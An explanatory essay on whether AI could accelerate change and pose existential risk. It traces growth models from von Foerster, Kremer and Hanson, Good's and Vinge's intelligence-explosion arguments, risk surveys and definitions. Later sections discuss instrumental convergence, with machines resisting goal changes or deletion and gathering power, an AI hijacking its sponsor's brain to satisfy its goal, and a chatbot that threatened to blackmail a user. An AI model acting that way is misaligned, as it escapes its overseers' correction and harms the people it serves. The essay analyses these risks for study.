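# Artificial intelligence, accelerating change and long-term risk

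## What is claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or proving a theorem. Since the 1960s, some scientists, economists and philosophers have argued that AI could matter more than almost any earlier invention. They note that the world economy now grows by a few per cent a year but hardly grew at all for most of the human past, and that a few inventions, including farming and the steam engine, seem to have sped up growth. If AI does the same, they reason, the coming decades could bring more change than the last few centuries did, and humanity might not survive that change or might lose its say in what happens afterwards.

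The AI of December 2026 is far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI system, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In everyday software work, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) cites a Google engineer whose AI coding tool took one hour to produce a prototype of a system that her team had spent a year exploring how to build.

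The argument from history contains three separate claims:

1. Change is unusually fast now, by the standard of the whole human past, and may get faster.
2. AI is the likeliest cause of a further speed-up, and it is dangerous.
3. AI therefore deserves more attention than it gets, or more than other threats get.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, but writers often don't separate them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for all of them together in *The "most important century" blog post series*. Readers can easily miss the move from one claim to the next, because anyone who accepts one will find the next more plausible.

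Someone can accept that the past two centuries saw the fastest change in history and still regard AI as one more useful machine, or expect it to remake the economy without putting anyone's survival at risk. Qureshi notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has called fears of extinction "preposterous" because he thinks engineers can make AI safe. Growth rates don't count against this view, because it is about whether AI can be made safe.

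The danger also doesn't depend on fast growth. Qureshi, who writes for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has warned about AI since 2016, bases her case on a rapid transformation of society. But she grants that somebody could use AI to design a new biological weapon even if the world otherwise changed little. Speed does seem to affect the size of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. Nobody can check these judgements yet, but they are consistent with the idea that slower progress would reduce the danger without removing it.

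How much attention a threat deserves depends on how dangerous it is, but also on how many people already work on it, whether more would help, and what they would otherwise be doing. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the gravest risks from AI, while the World Health Organization alone employs more than 8,000. The comparison is loose, since it sets specialists in one kind of disaster against the entire staff of a general health body. Even taken at face value, it supports only the more modest half of the claim, that AI gets too little attention. A reader could agree with that and still put nuclear weapons or pandemics first. Qureshi does not, but accepts that it is reasonable to work on something else.

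### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

At 2% a year, an economy doubles in about 35 years, and after a century it is seven times its original size. At 30% a year, a rate that some researchers think AI could bring about, it would double in under three years and after a century would be about 250 billion times its original size.

Both are cases of exponential growth, growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares an economy that grows at a steady 2% with one that starts at 2% and whose growth rate doubles every time its size does.

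| Doubling | Exponential: years taken | Hyperbolic: years taken | Hyperbolic: growth rate at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 25 | 2% |
| Second | 35 | 12.5 | 4% |
| Third | 35 | 6.3 | 8% |
| Fourth | 35 | 3.1 | 16% |
| Fifth | 35 | 1.6 | 32% |

The hyperbolic economy needs only 25 years for its first doubling because its growth rate rises during that time. After 47 years it is growing at 32% a year. The sum of its doubling times approaches 50 years but never passes it, however many doublings are included, so under the formula the economy becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy can do that, so something must break the pattern first, and the formula does not show what.

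"Unusually fast" and "getting faster" are therefore different claims. An economy growing at a steady 2% or 3% a year changes very fast by the standards of the year 1000, but its growth rate is not rising. Karnofsky adds that even the steady rate cannot last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms to sustain it. The arithmetic supports this, since 2% annual growth over that time would multiply output by a number with 87 digits. The present pace is therefore a short episode in a long history, but it need not end soon, and it could just as well end with growth fading as with a further leap.

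Output is only a rough measure of change. Qureshi thinks AI could transform how people live without an explosion in measured output. But direct measures of change are scarce. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concludes that discovery in mathematics has probably sped up but that the gain is hard to measure.

### Transformative AI and misalignment

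Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. He saw that this rough version left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed one, under which AI can qualify in any of three ways:

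- It can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology then drives a change on the required scale.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, without help and at a similar cost.
- It is itself the thing that drives the change, for instance as a means of surveillance or as an autonomous weapon.

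The detailed version is easier to use because people can test whether a system can do a given job, whereas nobody can apply the rough version until the transition is under way. Neither version requires a machine that resembles a human mind. This distinguishes transformative AI from artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and from superintelligence, which means one that far outdoes people in nearly everything. An AI that was very bad at most things could still be transformative if it were good enough at a few important ones.

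In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that people hear the definition and picture something too small, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution is much larger on those charts than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

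Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' worries about very powerful AI into two kinds, that people could turn it into a weapon and that they could lose control of it. Misalignment, which falls under the second worry, means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more widely, for a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society at large, depending on the context, so a system could be aligned with the company that built it and misaligned with everybody else. The report's example is an early version of a well-known chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though nobody had meant it to make threats. The episode is good evidence that developers do not fully determine what their systems do, but poor evidence that the chatbot had any lasting aim.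 The report leaves open whether such incidents foreshadow a real loss of control.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard account in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which lists three ways besides extinction that humanity could permanently lose its prospects. It might survive but never reach the level of technology it is capable of, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers. It might reach that level, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Or it might reach it in a good state and ruin its prospects later.

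Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why permanence matters so much. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1% would also end humanity's future. Survivors could otherwise rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years.

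Forecasters need something they can count, so the forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Global and existential catastrophes overlap but are not the same. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill few people and still count as existential.

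Other researchers set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic", which makes headline percentages easy to misread. In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts over the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median was 1% by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. These results do not conflict, because the Queensland study counts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher.

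### Longtermism, and worry without it

Parfit's comparison depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, write that ordinary appeals to think ahead cover decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists have thousands or even millions of years in mind. Strong longtermism puts improving the long-run future ahead of all other priorities.

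Many people who worry about AI hold neither view and do not need to. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade, Axios reported. A danger that near would threaten people alive today. The essayist Scott Alexander (2022) had already argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that AI with the wrong aims might kill "you and everyone you know", and that one can object to that without settling the moral standing of people in the year 30,000.

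Alexander also described a case in which longtermism would make a difference. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive, and suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. If only people alive today count, the options are equally good, each equivalent to saving 100 million lives. Preventing the war becomes far better once the donor also counts everyone who would never be born after it. Alexander thought that such clear-cut choices almost never come up in practice.

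William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, was less sure that the two outlooks would keep leading to the same conclusions. In a comment on Alexander's essay, he worried that people first drawn to the subject by the danger to themselves might later hear how much AI could do for them, decide that the risk was small compared with the benefit, and push for AI to arrive sooner.

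In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how launching superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people now alive, and finds a stronger case for launching than MacAskill had feared. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability *x* of killing everybody, and the alternative is never to launch it, then launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

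The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. When Bostrom assumes that waiting makes the launch safer, a delay is often best in his models, though usually one of a few years at most. He grants that the danger may be very great, but concludes that people now alive should often accept it. The answer can change when future generations are counted. Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that, in theory, even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. People can fear AI without being longtermists, but what they should want done about it may depend on whether they count future generations.

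## 1960 to 2000: the first equations of accelerating growth

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. The curve went to infinity on the date in the title.

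Von Foerster and his students started from textbook biology. If every member of a population has offspring at the same steady rate and lives equally long, the population grows exponentially. Real animals run short of food and room, so biologists usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students thought humans might differ because they can talk to one another. People who communicate can form coalitions against hunger, disease and bad weather, and larger coalitions should be stronger. Each additional person would then raise the population's growth rate a little.

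In their equation the yearly growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a constant that they estimated from the data. The best fit was k = 0.99. This is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost proportional to the population itself: twice as many people multiply about twice as fast. Solving the equation gives

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The bracket is the number of years left. With a century to go the formula gives 1.9 billion people, with ten years to go it gives 18 billion, and at zero it gives infinity. Each doubling uses up about half of the time that remains, so from 1960 the next one would have taken some 33 years. By 2016, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out, the population would have been doubling every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months.

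The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, which is impressive for a curve with three adjustable numbers that covers two thousand years. The paper playfully calculates that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the formula gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

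The exact day was partly a joke. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that his paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

### How the forecast did

The table sets the formula's value at the start of each year beside the approximate number of people alive.

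| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's projections seemed, if anything, too low. *Scientists Once Calculated the Date of Doomsday* (MacEachern, 2026) says they were more accurate than those of most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). MacEachern, a historian, dates the formula's failure to around 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) has the real population still ahead in 1994. The two accounts differ by about a year because the real population fell below the projection around then.

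The crossing makes the formula look better than it was. The world population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk points out, but under the formula it should have kept rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% by 1994. The mechanism therefore failed within about a decade of publication. The real population began above the formula's curve, at first pulled further ahead, and stayed above it until the 1990s, so anyone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have thought the theory was holding up very well.

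Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, the formula gives about 29 billion people for the start of 2026, which is far too many.

The prediction failed because the birth rate fell. In 1960 there were 32 births a year for every 1,000 people, and women had five children on average. Today there are 16 births per 1,000 people, and women have 2.2 children on average (Hart, 2026, *News just in*). Demographers now expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion late this century. In dozens of countries, concern has shifted to too few births (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

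Cohen's complaint, in Gibbs, is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the equation, in which more people always means faster growth, but a little harsh as a criticism of the paper. Von Foerster and his students had written that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible ways to do this.

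A reader's letter to von Foerster in November 1960 turned out to be a better guide to the next sixty years than his equation. MacEachern (2026) describes the letter in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. It came from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon be under control. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it.

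Von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). But when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", he and his students defended it with a straight face. The economist Javier Birchenall marked the paper's anniversary with a retrospective in *Science*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, says the retrospective covers the paper's modelling innovation, early successes and eventual failure, but misses its tongue-in-cheek side. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks he wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself, and to urge people to act on population before scarce resources limited it.

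Rocha relies partly on his memory of a conversation, and the paper is less reassuring than he makes it sound, since its authors expected population control to be extraordinarily difficult. But his general point still holds. Population stopped following the curve because people changed their behaviour, and no one could have predicted that change from two thousand years of population totals.

### Kremer's loop from people to ideas

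"Coalitions" were a loose explanation for such a precise curve. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), gave a tighter one by combining two older ideas, which Collins (2013) separates in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*.

One is that more people have more ideas. Economists call technology nonrival because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Once somebody has designed a plough, a million farmers can copy the design as easily as one can. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast.

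The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that the food supply limits the population. In a Malthusian world, a better plough makes people richer only for a while. They have more surviving children, the land has to feed more people, and income per person falls back to subsistence. Over the centuries, better technology increases the population but leaves people about as poor as before.

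In symbols, the argument takes four steps:

1. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, extra hands on the same land add less and less.
2. Output per head always returns to subsistence, which makes the population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
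3. Technology improves at a rate of g × p a year, where g measures how inventive each person is.
4. The population therefore grows at a rate of g × p/(1−α) a year, which is proportional to p.

The last line is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer derived this hyperbola from a model of farmers and inventors, which also led to other predictions.

Kremer first checked whether the population growth rate had risen in line with population size, using estimates that went back a million years. As a rough check, the world's population grew from about 170 million to 265 million between the years 1 and 1000, or 0.04% a year, and from 1.8 billion to 2.5 billion between 1900 and 1950, or 0.66% a year. The later population was ten times as large and grew about fifteen times as fast. Over the whole series, Kremer found that each additional billion people went with roughly half a percentage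 point more growth a year. At that rate, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by more than 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%.

The fit up to the 1960s is less conclusive than it looks. Population figures for the distant past are mostly guesswork, based on a few archaeological finds and an assumed number of people per square kilometre. When scholars fill the gaps by assuming smooth growth, they make a smooth curve easier to find. The proportionality could also have another cause, such as a warmer climate or better trade routes, that raised both population and inventiveness.

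His other test avoids part of this problem. During the last ice age, people could walk between Asia and the Americas, and between Australia and Tasmania. When the ice melted, about 12,000 years ago, the rising sea cut these regions off from one another. Kremer assumed that they had started with much the same technology, so the larger regions had more people. If people produce ideas, the larger regions should then have advanced faster and been ahead by 1500, just before European ships reconnected the regions.

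The ranking came out broadly as the theory predicts:

- Europe, Asia and Africa together, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre.
- The Americas had farming, cities and calendars, with about 0.4 people per square kilometre.
- Australia had only foragers, at about 0.03 people per square kilometre.
- Tasmania had a few thousand people with a simpler toolkit than the mainland's. They had even stopped making bone tools.
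- Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland, had nobody. Its people had died out within a few thousand years of the sea cutting them off.

Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's conclusion that such facts are hard to square with models in which technology advances regardless of population. The test is clever because nobody chose how much land each region had. But it has only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia had wheat, rice, horses and cattle, while Australia had almost nothing to domesticate. The Tasmanian case is probably the most telling, since a small population with few teachers might explain why people would lose a tool they already had, and the climate doesn't. Even so, the test supports only the claim that larger populations innovate more, not the exact proportionality that produces a hyperbola.

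Kremer was writing thirty years after population growth had peaked, so he had to explain why the loop had stopped. In a fuller version of the model, population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are well off. Better technology then raises incomes without increasing the population, which no longer grows towards infinity.

### Hanson's separate phases

The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the same long record differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that a handful of exponential phases could fit estimates of world output covering two million years. In each phase, output grew at a steady rate until a much faster phase took over.

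| Phase | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the figure Hanson's fit gives for industry. In the fit, the modern economy was still a blend of farming and industry, and would reach that pace only once industry had fully taken over. Doubling that quickly requires growth of about 11% a year, but in the quarter of a century since Hanson's fit, world growth has stayed at around 3% and shown no sign of moving towards that rate.

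Hanson then asked what another phase would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next phase sped up by similar ratios from industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Each earlier phase had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one began. If industry did the same, a new phase could begin within a century. Hanson said only that the data "weakly" suggested this, and that caution is warranted because the extrapolation rests on two transitions.

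If growth follows a hyperbola, as in Kremer's reading, it should have kept speeding up after 1960, and it didn't. If history comes in phases, as in Hanson's, decades of steady growth are normal and don't indicate when the next jump is due. On this point the record since 1960 favours Hanson. But he had more freedom to fit the past, since each phase has its own growth rate and starting date. The evidence from before 1500 is also too coarse to distinguish a smooth curve from a series of separate phases.

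Neither the steps nor the curve explains why growth should speed up again. Kremer's mechanism had stopped, and Hanson's phases described what had happened. The argument about AI works only if something causes the next acceleration.

### Good and Vinge on machines that design machines

In 1965, Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything else,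 as long as the first such machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

Good's argument uses no population figures or economic history, so the failure of von Foerster's forecast doesn't weaken it. But a machine that can improve its own design won't necessarily keep improving by the same amount or at the same speed. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points and each later one yields 80% as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 50 points. If each redesign instead yields 120% as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Good's reasoning shows that a feedback loop would exist, but whether it levels off or grows without limit depends on whether the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

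Sceptics have mostly challenged this point. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, argued that limits on the size and speed of computers would stop a self-improving machine from getting further than ordinary engineering would, though it might get there a little sooner. Good's supporters can reply that these limits may lie very far above human ability, and that a machine that levelled off at a thousand times the intelligence of its makers would still far surpass them.

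Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, revived the argument in 1993 with a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, as von Foerster's does in November 2026. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. Vinge used it to mean the point beyond which people can no longer foresee events, because minds greater than theirs are causing them.

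Vinge added two things to Good's argument, the first of which was about speed. Animals adapt through natural selection, which tests each change on living bodies over generations. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that surpassed humans to bring a similarly large speed-up. The analogy doesn't show how big the next step would be, but it explains why he thought changes that people expected in a million years might come within a century.

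Second, Vinge considered more routes to superhuman intelligence. It might come from a single computer, a large network, people working closely with machines, or biology that improves the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### How software could stand in for people

Good's argument is about how clever one machine could become. A less demanding version of the case for AI requires only that machines be about as good as people and that there can be very many of them.

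Kremer's loop broke in the 1960s. More people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still make the world richer, but a richer world no longer produces more people at an ever faster rate, because parents spend the extra income on other things. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) calls that year the one in which the singularity was cancelled. Better machines for each worker made up for some of the loss, but industry could not turn money into more researchers nearly as fast as before.

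AI might make growth hyperbolic again. If a program can do a researcher's work, its owner can use the income from new ideas to buy more computers and run more copies, which then produce more ideas. In Kremer's third step, p would stand for people and working copies together. Each doubling of output could pay for twice as many copies, which would double the rate at which technology improves. This loop could also run much faster than before, because a human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, while a program takes minutes to copy. Most of the delay would come from waiting for chips and electricity.

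Hanson had worked on part of this around the time he described his phases. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he modelled an economy in which computers first help workers and later replace them in most jobs. The number of workers can then grow as fast as factories can build computers. He found that economic growth could rise tenfold or more, while wages fell along with the price of the machines. Between 2020 and 2023, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, two researchers at Open Philanthropy, treated the economists' version of the loop much more fully.

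Several obstacles could keep the loop from closing. The software has to cover nearly all of the work. If people must still do a tenth of the work behind each discovery, and that tenth gets no faster, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold, however many copies are running. Copies of one program may also produce similar ideas, so a million of them would produce fewer than a million times as many distinct ideas as one. New ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case some of the extra effort would only keep the rate of discovery from falling. And running more copies can't shorten an experiment that needs a full growing season.

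People could also choose to stop, as they did with births. Population growth slowed because millions of couples independently decided to have fewer children, and they seldom lost out to their neighbours as a result. Vinge argued that automation is different because its economic and military advantages are so great that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. If he is right, individual choice would limit the second loop much less than it did the first, and slowing it down would take agreement between rivals.

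## 1984 to 2014: how AI came to be listed among threats to human survival

Good and Vinge wrote about what machines might become. Most people who worried about human extinction at that time had nuclear war in mind.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. He added that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and that those years may be a tiny fraction of its history if people do not destroy themselves. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He expected the next few centuries to be humanity's most dangerous, because science had made the world change faster than ever and would soon let people transform themselves and their descendants.

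The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped to alert the public to nuclear winter, had made a similar claim in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that civilisations on many planets reach a point where their technology can destroy them. Some limit its use and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. Philosophers later turned both Parfit's "hinge" and Sagan's "time of perils" into formal hypotheses. Sagan also warned that a defence can become a threat, since a country that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also direct one towards it.

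Both men thought the danger came from technology more than from nature, and one argument for that doesn't depend on any particular invention. Humans have existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million. Natural risk therefore looks much lower than 1% a century, whereas humans have no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons. Bostrom (2002) reasons similarly in *Existential Risks* but notes that only survivors can look back, so people would find an unbroken record even if they had been extremely lucky.

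In the same paper, Bostrom included AI in a ranked list of ways intelligent life on Earth could suddenly end. First was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and eat living matter. Nuclear war was second. Third was the possibility that people live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of genetically engineered germs, with asteroids tenth and runaway global warming eleventh. Bostrom's example of bad programming was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked.

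He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and it is useful for little more than that, since the robots at the top of the list are still hypothetical 24 years later. He also wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but gave no date or calculation.

### The 2008 survey

Six years later, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference on such risks for their best guesses about individual disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for several of these disasters.

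| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

Participants thought AI less likely than nuclear war to kill a million people, but five times as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median chance of extinction is the same as the median chance of a billion deaths. For nuclear war it is a tenth as high, and for a natural pandemic a hundredth. Ratios between medians of separate answers are only rough, but the pattern suggests that participants expected some people to survive a nuclear war or pandemic that killed a billion, and doubted that anyone would survive an AI disaster on that scale.

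The survey was informal, and the people who answered it had chosen to spend several days at a conference about catastrophe. One speaker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written a chapter on the dangers of AI for a book that the organisers launched on the first evening. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people replied. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians. They told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The survey shows that by 2008 people who thought about such threats ranked AI at or near the top, but it is very weak evidence about the size of the danger.

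### Power and aims

Yudkowsky's chapter (2006) is one of the main sources of the case for singling out AI among threats to human survival. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in California, and could find no major works on the subject to cite when he drafted the chapter. Bostrom later made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

The case for treating AI as a threat begins with the claim that intelligence is a source of power. Yudkowsky uses the word "intelligence" for the difference between species, on a scale from the amoeba to the human, where the village idiot and Einstein sit at almost the same point. Humans had no great advantage in claws or teeth, but they came to dominate lions and wolves by inventing things that no lion could have anticipated. People often picture intelligence as the cleverness of a gifted professor, and object that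 it is no match for money or a gun. Yudkowsky replies that human intelligence produced both money and guns.

A machine that outthought its opponents could study what they were doing and plan around it, unlike an asteroid, a virus or a warming climate. An asteroid's destructive power depends on its mass and speed, which don't change when astronomers spot it. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but only through blind mutation, and a warming climate can't adapt to get around a carbon tax.

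Human power depended on hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated tools as well as intelligence. A genius alone in a forest would not be powerful. The argument also needs a much stronger premise than that intelligence helps. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, the premise is that an early superintelligence would be able to take control of any resource on Earth, including people. But a machine might be cleverer than everyone and still have to wait for factories, experiments and human cooperation. The premise is easier to believe of millions of copies that already run companies, laboratories and weapons than of one program on one computer.

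Great ability is more alarming if it can come without good aims, and Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it can. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and holds that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, along which a mind can vary independently. A machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom also borrows a character from Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except any that will fall on a Tuesday, to show that someone with odd aims may be irrational but could still plan superbly.

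The thesis is hard to fault as a claim about which minds are possible, but it doesn't show which are likely. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one with humanlike values. Today's methods make that doubtful. Companies train their models on a vast amount of human writing and then reward the answers that people approve of, so the resulting models are not a random sample of all possible minds.

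A system rewarded for approval may learn to aim at the approval itself. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Once it is strong enough, it can put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully but is not what anyone intended.

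An AI can be given the wrong aims, unlike an asteroid, a virus or a warming climate, which have no aims. The past behaviour of these other threats is also a better guide to their future. According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, an object at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every half a million years, which is a chance of one in 5,000 per century. Yudkowsky points out that no such statistics exist for AI, and he thinks this makes AI more worrying. The lack of statistics is also a reason to distrust any precise estimate of the risk, high or low.

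### Whether machines would seek power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so very different machines would tend to pursue them, even one with a goal as harmless-sounding as counting sand. He calls this instrumental convergence. A machine can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine gathers. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish the job and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

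Bostrom attached conditions to his argument that popular versions often omit. The paperclip machine keeps checking only if checking uses up nothing it values. A program that expects an exact copy to carry on its work may have no reason to avoid deletion. A machine among equally strong rivals might do better by bargaining than by taking things by force. A machine could also have a reason to seek power that its other reasons outweigh, just as most people could use more money but few would rob a bank to get it.

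Yann LeCun rejects the argument at a more basic level. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, humans want to survive and gain status because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, whereas machines will have such drives only if somebody builds them in.

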